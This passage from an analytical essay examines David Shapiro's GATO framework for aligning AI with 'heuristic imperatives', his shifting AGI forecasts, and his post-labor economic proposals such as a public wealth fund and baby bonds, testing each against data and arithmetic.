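Shapiro and his followers took the imperatives furthest in the GATO framework. *Shapiro's GATO, a rare attempt at community action to Align AI*, a blog post from May 2023, quotes at length from the video that introduced the framework. Shapiro called GATO the "crowning achievement" of his work and of his growing community, whose members compared its seven layers to a burrito. He said they would "ride this wave" of new models instead of calling for a moratorium, more than a year before his video against a pause.

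The lowest layer consists of public datasets and models trained on the imperatives. Shapiro contrasted this with the usual training on human feedback, which he said teaches a model what people want instead of what all life needs. The next layer is the design of agents that check their own conduct, and the one above it is the networks of aligned systems. The remaining layers are about persuasion. Companies would adopt the framework to reduce their risks and improve their reputations. Governments would encourage it with grants and tax breaks, or require it by law. Countries would contribute in proportion to their GDP to an international research body modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The top layer is a worldwide consensus, which supporters would build through YouTube, Reddit, universities and the press.

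Independent local groups called GATO cells were supposed to carry out the plan. Anyone could start without permission and work at whatever level suited them. This made it easy to join, but it also left nobody responsible for the hard parts, such as getting a law passed.

The blogger, who had worked on local, national and international policy, thought GATO was the best set of proposals they had seen. They also found it overly optimistic and said it became less convincing as it moved through the layers. They pointed to the repeated failures of United Nations climate conferences as a sign that agreement would be hard to reach in time.

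That criticism has held up well. The upper layers mostly list reasons why companies and governments should want the framework, and there is no public sign that any of them adopted it or that a local cell produced results. The followers' page on the imperatives is still marked as a work in progress. Shapiro later left alignment research.

A smaller project addressed the more practical problem of testing whether a model follows the imperatives. In *Heuristic Imperatives Assessment Framework*, jormeijer proposed giving a model difficult scenarios and scoring its responses against criteria for each imperative. Whoever wrote a scenario would give each criterion a weight and explain why. In the sample file, recognizing harm has a weight of 0.9 and evaluating the effect on prosperity has a weight of 0.7.

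These numbers only illustrate the format, but users of the scheme would have had to state how much each aim counts in a given case, which the GATO volunteers never did. Their answers could also have shown whether people agree on the weights. The public repository has seven recorded changes and no releases. Its list of future work includes writing more scenarios, improving the scoring and finding out whether the framework helps.

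Shapiro also had admirers outside this circle of volunteers. Futurati Podcast's *Could heuristic imperatives solve the AI alignment problem?* introduces an interview with him by praising his "tangible solutions". Lara Scheibling and David Rostcheck gave the proposal its strongest written endorsement, in a draft essay on relations between people and AI. They want a society that treats every participant, human or machine, as a subject rather than an object, and they call the imperatives "the best currently known alignment system" for that purpose.

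Supporters of the heuristic imperatives like their universal scope and relative terms such as "increase". They argue that a general word like "suffering" makes a model consider what others actually need, and that having three aims in tension makes it reject any plan that serves one at the expense of the others. They also like the imperatives' optimism, which they attribute to Shapiro's love of *Star Trek*.

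Most of these are reasons to think the aims are well written. Scheibling and Rostcheck assume, without citing a test, that a model would weigh other people's needs and reject the lopsided plan. They label the essay an incomplete draft, and it was never finished in that form. The only entry under a heading for other promising approaches is "Heuristic imperatives", followed by a dash.

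## The forecasts: AGI by September 2024 and an economy without wages

### AGI in seven months

By about February 2024, Shapiro was telling viewers that AGI was seven months away. Podm8's *Artificial Intelligence Masterclass*, an index of the fan-run audio feed, lists the video under a title that ends "AGI in 7 Months! | GPT, AI Agents, Sora & Search". Seven months before September is February, which is also when OpenAI first showed Sora, its video generator. The title begins with "OpenAI's 'AGI Pieces'", so he apparently reasoned that OpenAI had already built most of the parts of a general system and would soon put them together.

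Shapiro did not define AGI in the video's title, and people supplied their own definitions. In a forum thread named after the video, *OpenAI's "AGI Pieces" SHOCK the Entire Industry! AGI in 7 Months!*, the first poster used about the most demanding definition possible, AI that can do "absolutely any task" a human mind can. The poster also mistook Shapiro's forecast for an announcement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. One reader asked for a brief explanation of AGI, and another found the news mind-blowing but admitted not understanding how any of it worked.

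By July, Shapiro had retreated from his forecast. Future Tech Stories reported that he now talked about "transformative AI" and expected large effects between 2027 and 2030. The term usually means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whereas AGI refers to what a system can do, so he had changed what he was predicting as well as the date.

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Shapiro posted two videos about it the next day under its code name, Strawberry, according to My Podcast Data. On 17 September he posted "AGI is Almost Here! What comes next? What's left to do?", which Video Highlight lists, so by his own description AGI had not yet arrived. His viewers seem to have been more cautious about the step from AGI to superintelligence (ASI). He titled a video of 2 September "From AGI to ASI?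 45% say it'll take YEARS!", and the figure probably came from one of the audience polls he was running that summer.

How far Shapiro's forecast missed depends on the definition of AGI. In December 2024 Vahid Kazemi of OpenAI wrote that AGI already existed and that o1 made this clearer, because the technology was "better than most humans at most tasks". The NESS's *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024) quotes the post as the latest contribution to a debate likely to last a long time. The forecast was right almost to the week by Kazemi's standard, but badly wrong by the forum poster's. Shapiro can't claim the looser standard afterward if he hadn't set it beforehand, so the forecast counts as a miss, though a less foolish one than it looked in July, when he himself was saying that AI had slowed down.

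### Later timelines

Shapiro's confidence kept changing. On 14 April 2025 he published his five nightmares about AI hitting a wall, according to the newsletter's list of economics posts. Four days later he released a video about o3, the successor to o1, and said the model had crossed a threshold. The GitHub user gwpl posted a transcript of that video, with notes and an AI-written summary, in *Extending Cognitive Horizon Concept*. In the summary, Shapiro's timeline is "AGI by late 2024", and an early form of AGI already exists in 2025. If the summary is accurate, he had come to treat the models of late 2024 as the start of AGI and did not think his forecast had been wrong.

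By 2026 Shapiro held that "functional AGI" was already here, according to *AI Broke Capitalism Heres the Fix*, a post on the software vendor's blog that promoted his crowdfunding campaign. "Functional" presumably means that a system can do the work, even if it falls short in other ways.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines AGI more strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* that he expected AGI within two to three years. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. A forecast like that can be publicly shown to be wrong, but it's hard to say what would count against "functional AGI".

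Like Shapiro, many experts changed their minds. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts how they doubted short timelines during 2025, then suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion in early 2026. A later 80,000 Hours review, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), treats the gap between clean and messy work as one of the biggest open questions in forecasting. Researchers have tried to measure this gap by having AI managers run a real café and a shop, handling staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Shapiro's economic forecast depends heavily on how quickly the gap closes.

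### From wages to ownership

Post-labor economics rests on whether a machine can do a particular job "better, faster, cheaper, safer" than a person, which doesn't require AGI in Hassabis's sense. Where a machine can, Shapiro expects employers to buy it, because a firm that keeps its workers will lose customers to a competitor with lower costs. On The Jim Rutt Show he divided what people sell at work into strength, dexterity, cognition and empathy. Machines took over much of the strength long ago and are now moving into the other three. He estimated that a humanoid robot's labor would eventually cost about one to three dollars an hour.

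Each firm saves money by cutting its payroll, but its workers are other firms' customers. If most firms cut their payrolls, they can produce more while households can afford less, which Shapiro calls the economic agency paradox. But the money saved on wages goes to owners, who can spend or invest it, and governments can borrow and spend when private demand is weak. Shapiro answers, in a December 2025 essay summarized by Personal Learnings, that the money will pool in corporate treasuries instead of returning to households. That is plausible if profits go mainly to people who already have more than they spend, but how far demand would fall is an empirical question and can't be inferred from automation alone.

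The last step is to identify what could replace wages. In *Who Owns the Automated Future?*, an interview he published in his newsletter, Shapiro sorts household income into wages, transfers such as Social Security, and returns on capital such as dividends and rent. If wages shrink, transfers and capital remain. He thinks living mainly on transfers is dangerous because a government can cut them off, which leaves capital as the main source of income. He still wants a permanent universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, but only as a supplement.

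Bargaining power matters to Shapiro as much as money. Workers can threaten to strike or quit, but that threat stops working once nobody needs their labor. Shareholders with votes would have a different kind of bargaining power, since they could influence what the robot companies and power plants do.

### Three measures and one household

Shapiro's first priority for the United States is a public wealth fund. Companies would pay part of their taxes in shares, perhaps 1% of their stock each year for ten years, and the fund would pay dividends to households or help pay for public services. His second priority is a capital account for every child, often called a baby bond. He also wants tax breaks for retiring owners who sell to their employees through a trust, as some British owners do, so that people who help automate their own jobs would own part of the result.

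A hypothetical household has an income of $70,000 a year, made up of $60,000 in wages, $6,000 in transfers and $4,000 in returns on capital. If automation halves the wages, income falls to $40,000. To replace the lost $30,000 at a 4% annual payout, the household would need $750,000 in assets.

If American companies were worth $70 trillion in total and each had given the fund 10% of its shares, the fund would hold $7 trillion. Paying out 4% a year would provide $280 billion, or about $2,150 for each of 130 million households, which is 7% of the gap. A baby bond would help even less at first. The federal government's new Trump Accounts give eligible children $1,000 each, which would grow to about $2,400 in 18 years at 5% and then pay less than $100 a year.

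Shapiro accepts that no single measure, including the Trump Accounts, is enough. He could also reply that automation would make companies far more valuable. If they became worth five times as much, the fund would pay each household nearly $11,000. Still, much of the plan depends on that growth. In March 2026 he described eight measures that he claimed would together more than double median household income, to about $140,000. The household above would need $100,000 a year on top of its reduced income to reach that figure.

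gwpl's notes describe a more local scheme he had in April 2025. Each county would set up cooperatives around whatever it has, such as sunlight or a fishery, and pay residents a dividend. In the worked example, a crowded county like Los Angeles pays $500 a month and a thinly populated, resource-rich one pays $2,500, so people gradually move to where the dividends are higher. The $2,500 would exactly fill our household's gap. But the notes also list two problems with the scheme: a poor county has no money to build the first solar farm, and people with family ties or without savings can't easily move.

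Political risk is a weaker reason to prefer ownership than Shapiro suggests. A government can raid a wealth fund just as it can cut a benefit, and he admits that a future governor or president would be tempted to. He therefore wants constitutional protection, as Alaska gives the principal of its oil fund. But he says the same protection would make UBI durable too, so durability isn't a reason to prefer the fund. Protecting the principal also doesn't guarantee a payout. Shapiro says there might be none in a bad year, which a household could tolerate if the payout were a bonus, but not if it needed the money for groceries.

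Privately held shares avoid part of this problem because a legislature can't simply cancel them, but people who need cash may sell theirs.

### Thirty to fifty years

In April 2025, the same month he predicted autonomous superintelligence by 2027, Shapiro estimated that the full economic transition would take 30 to 50 years. The two forecasts are compatible because inventing a machine takes much less time than rebuilding an economy around it. He expected agents to take over keyboard-and-screen jobs over roughly seven years, and robots to surpass human bodies in ten to twenty years. Cheap intelligence would still leave other bottlenecks, such as timber for houses and batteries for robots, and households would need decades to build up capital.

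Other forecasters also separate what AI can do from how quickly it is adopted. Commenters in Astral Codex Ten's *Define AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work* discuss a forecast that gives such a system a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. One calculated that, after the forecaster's separate allowance for slow adoption, the chance of an actual collapse by then was only about 6%.

Shapiro's two timelines create a serious problem for his plan, though. If office jobs disappear within a decade and broad ownership takes three to five decades, millions of people would spend many years with neither wages nor much capital. They would have to live on transfers, an arrangement he considers dangerous. He doubts society would wait even 20 or 30 years for a solution, but he also warns against remaking it overnight, because past attempts killed millions.

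### Will there be new work?

Economists usually answer predictions of permanent joblessness by saying that there is no fixed amount of work to be done. When machines make some things cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, and tasks appear that nobody had thought of. Shapiro agrees that this has happened, citing cloud engineers and podcasters, but he denies that any economic law requires a person to do the new tasks. Farm workers could move to factories and factory workers to offices because people still had abilities that machines lacked. If machines match people in all four of his categories, he thinks displaced workers will have no other kind of work to move into.

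That is his best argument, but it is about the future, and he weakens it by claiming that the past already supports him. In a June 2025 post called "Technology does NOT create new jobs!", he argued that automation creates new job titles but reduces the total number of jobs. He is right that American manufacturing employment has fallen since its 1979 peak of about 19.6 million, but total American employment has grown by more than half since then.

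A subtler objection comes from the theory of comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, there may not be enough of them to do everything, so it can be more profitable to use them where they are most valuable and hire people for the rest. A company that earns a fortune using its data center to design drugs won't use it to answer a dentist's phone. But if anyone can buy more robot labor at three dollars an hour, few employers will pay a person much more for the same work. Comparative advantage can therefore preserve jobs that don't pay enough to live on, which leaves Shapiro's concern about household income unresolved.

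People may also want humans to do some jobs, such as performing in a theater or caring for the sick. Shapiro accepts this and has tried to estimate how much work it would preserve. In April 2025 he put the share of protected jobs at about 20%, because they depend on legal liability, authenticity or trust. In January 2026 he argued that only 12% to 15% of adults would be in the labor force, because this kind of work needs human attention, which is limited. The two estimates are close, since about 60% of American adults have a job now and 20% of that is 12%.

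He is less consistent about liability. He listed it as a source of protected jobs, but a few months later, on The Jim Rutt Show, he dismissed the idea that it would keep people employed, arguing that anyone harmed by a machine can sue its owner.

### What the job numbers show

Shapiro has also claimed that the job losses have begun. In a newsletter post on 1 August 2025, he estimated that AI and automation had eliminated 300,000 to 500,000 American jobs in the first seven months of that year. Employers had explicitly blamed AI for fewer than 30,000 layoffs in that period, and he inferred the rest from signs such as output growing faster than hours worked. In February 2026 he gave a lower estimate for the whole of 2025, of 200,000 to 300,000 jobs lost or never created.

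One of his methods for the second estimate was to count layoffs above the normal level, subtract those due to tariffs, federal job cuts and the technology industry's correction after overhiring, and attribute the rest to AI. Any cause he missed or underestimated therefore inflates the AI total. Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That count covers three and a half years, while Shapiro's estimate covers one. The comparison is slightly unfair to him because Goldman's count leaves out people whom companies decided not to hire, but it may also include cuts that companies blamed on AI and would have made anyway.

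The best evidence in Shapiro's favor concerns young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This fits his view that job losses may take the form of people not being hired. It also points to a gap in his plan, since a trust that gives shares to employees doesn't help people the company never hired. But the researchers found no widespread displacement, while Shapiro forecasts it for nearly everyone.

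Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). This can't refute his estimate for 2025, because even 300,000 people are less than 0.2% of the American labor force. But it counts against his May 2026 argument that the post-labor economy is already building itself, at least if that means a general fall in work. Hiring has stalled, which could be an early sign of what he expects or an ordinary slowdown, but a collapse in wages and consumer demand would look very different.

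### The Labor/Zero book

Shapiro had been planning a book on post-labor economics since at least November 2024, when he released a video manifesto with 11 policy proposals. The book's working title was then *The Great Decoupling*, according to Video Highlight's *A Post-Labor Economics Manifesto*. He gave readers an update on the book on 3 January 2026, days after launching the Labor/Zero movement. By March 2026 the manuscript, retitled *Labor/Zero*, had reached 180,000 words.

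*The Post Labor Revolution Has Begun*, another post on the vendor's blog, reports that the book's Kickstarter campaign closed in mid-April 2026 with more than $46,000. This was about five times the goal, which was probably around $9,000, and the average backer gave less than $50. The total is good for a self-published economics book but small for a movement to abolish the need for work. *AI Is Killing Work This Is the Plan*, published on the same blog after the campaign had passed its goal but while the book was still "upcoming", says Shapiro hoped to make his framework normal within five to ten years.
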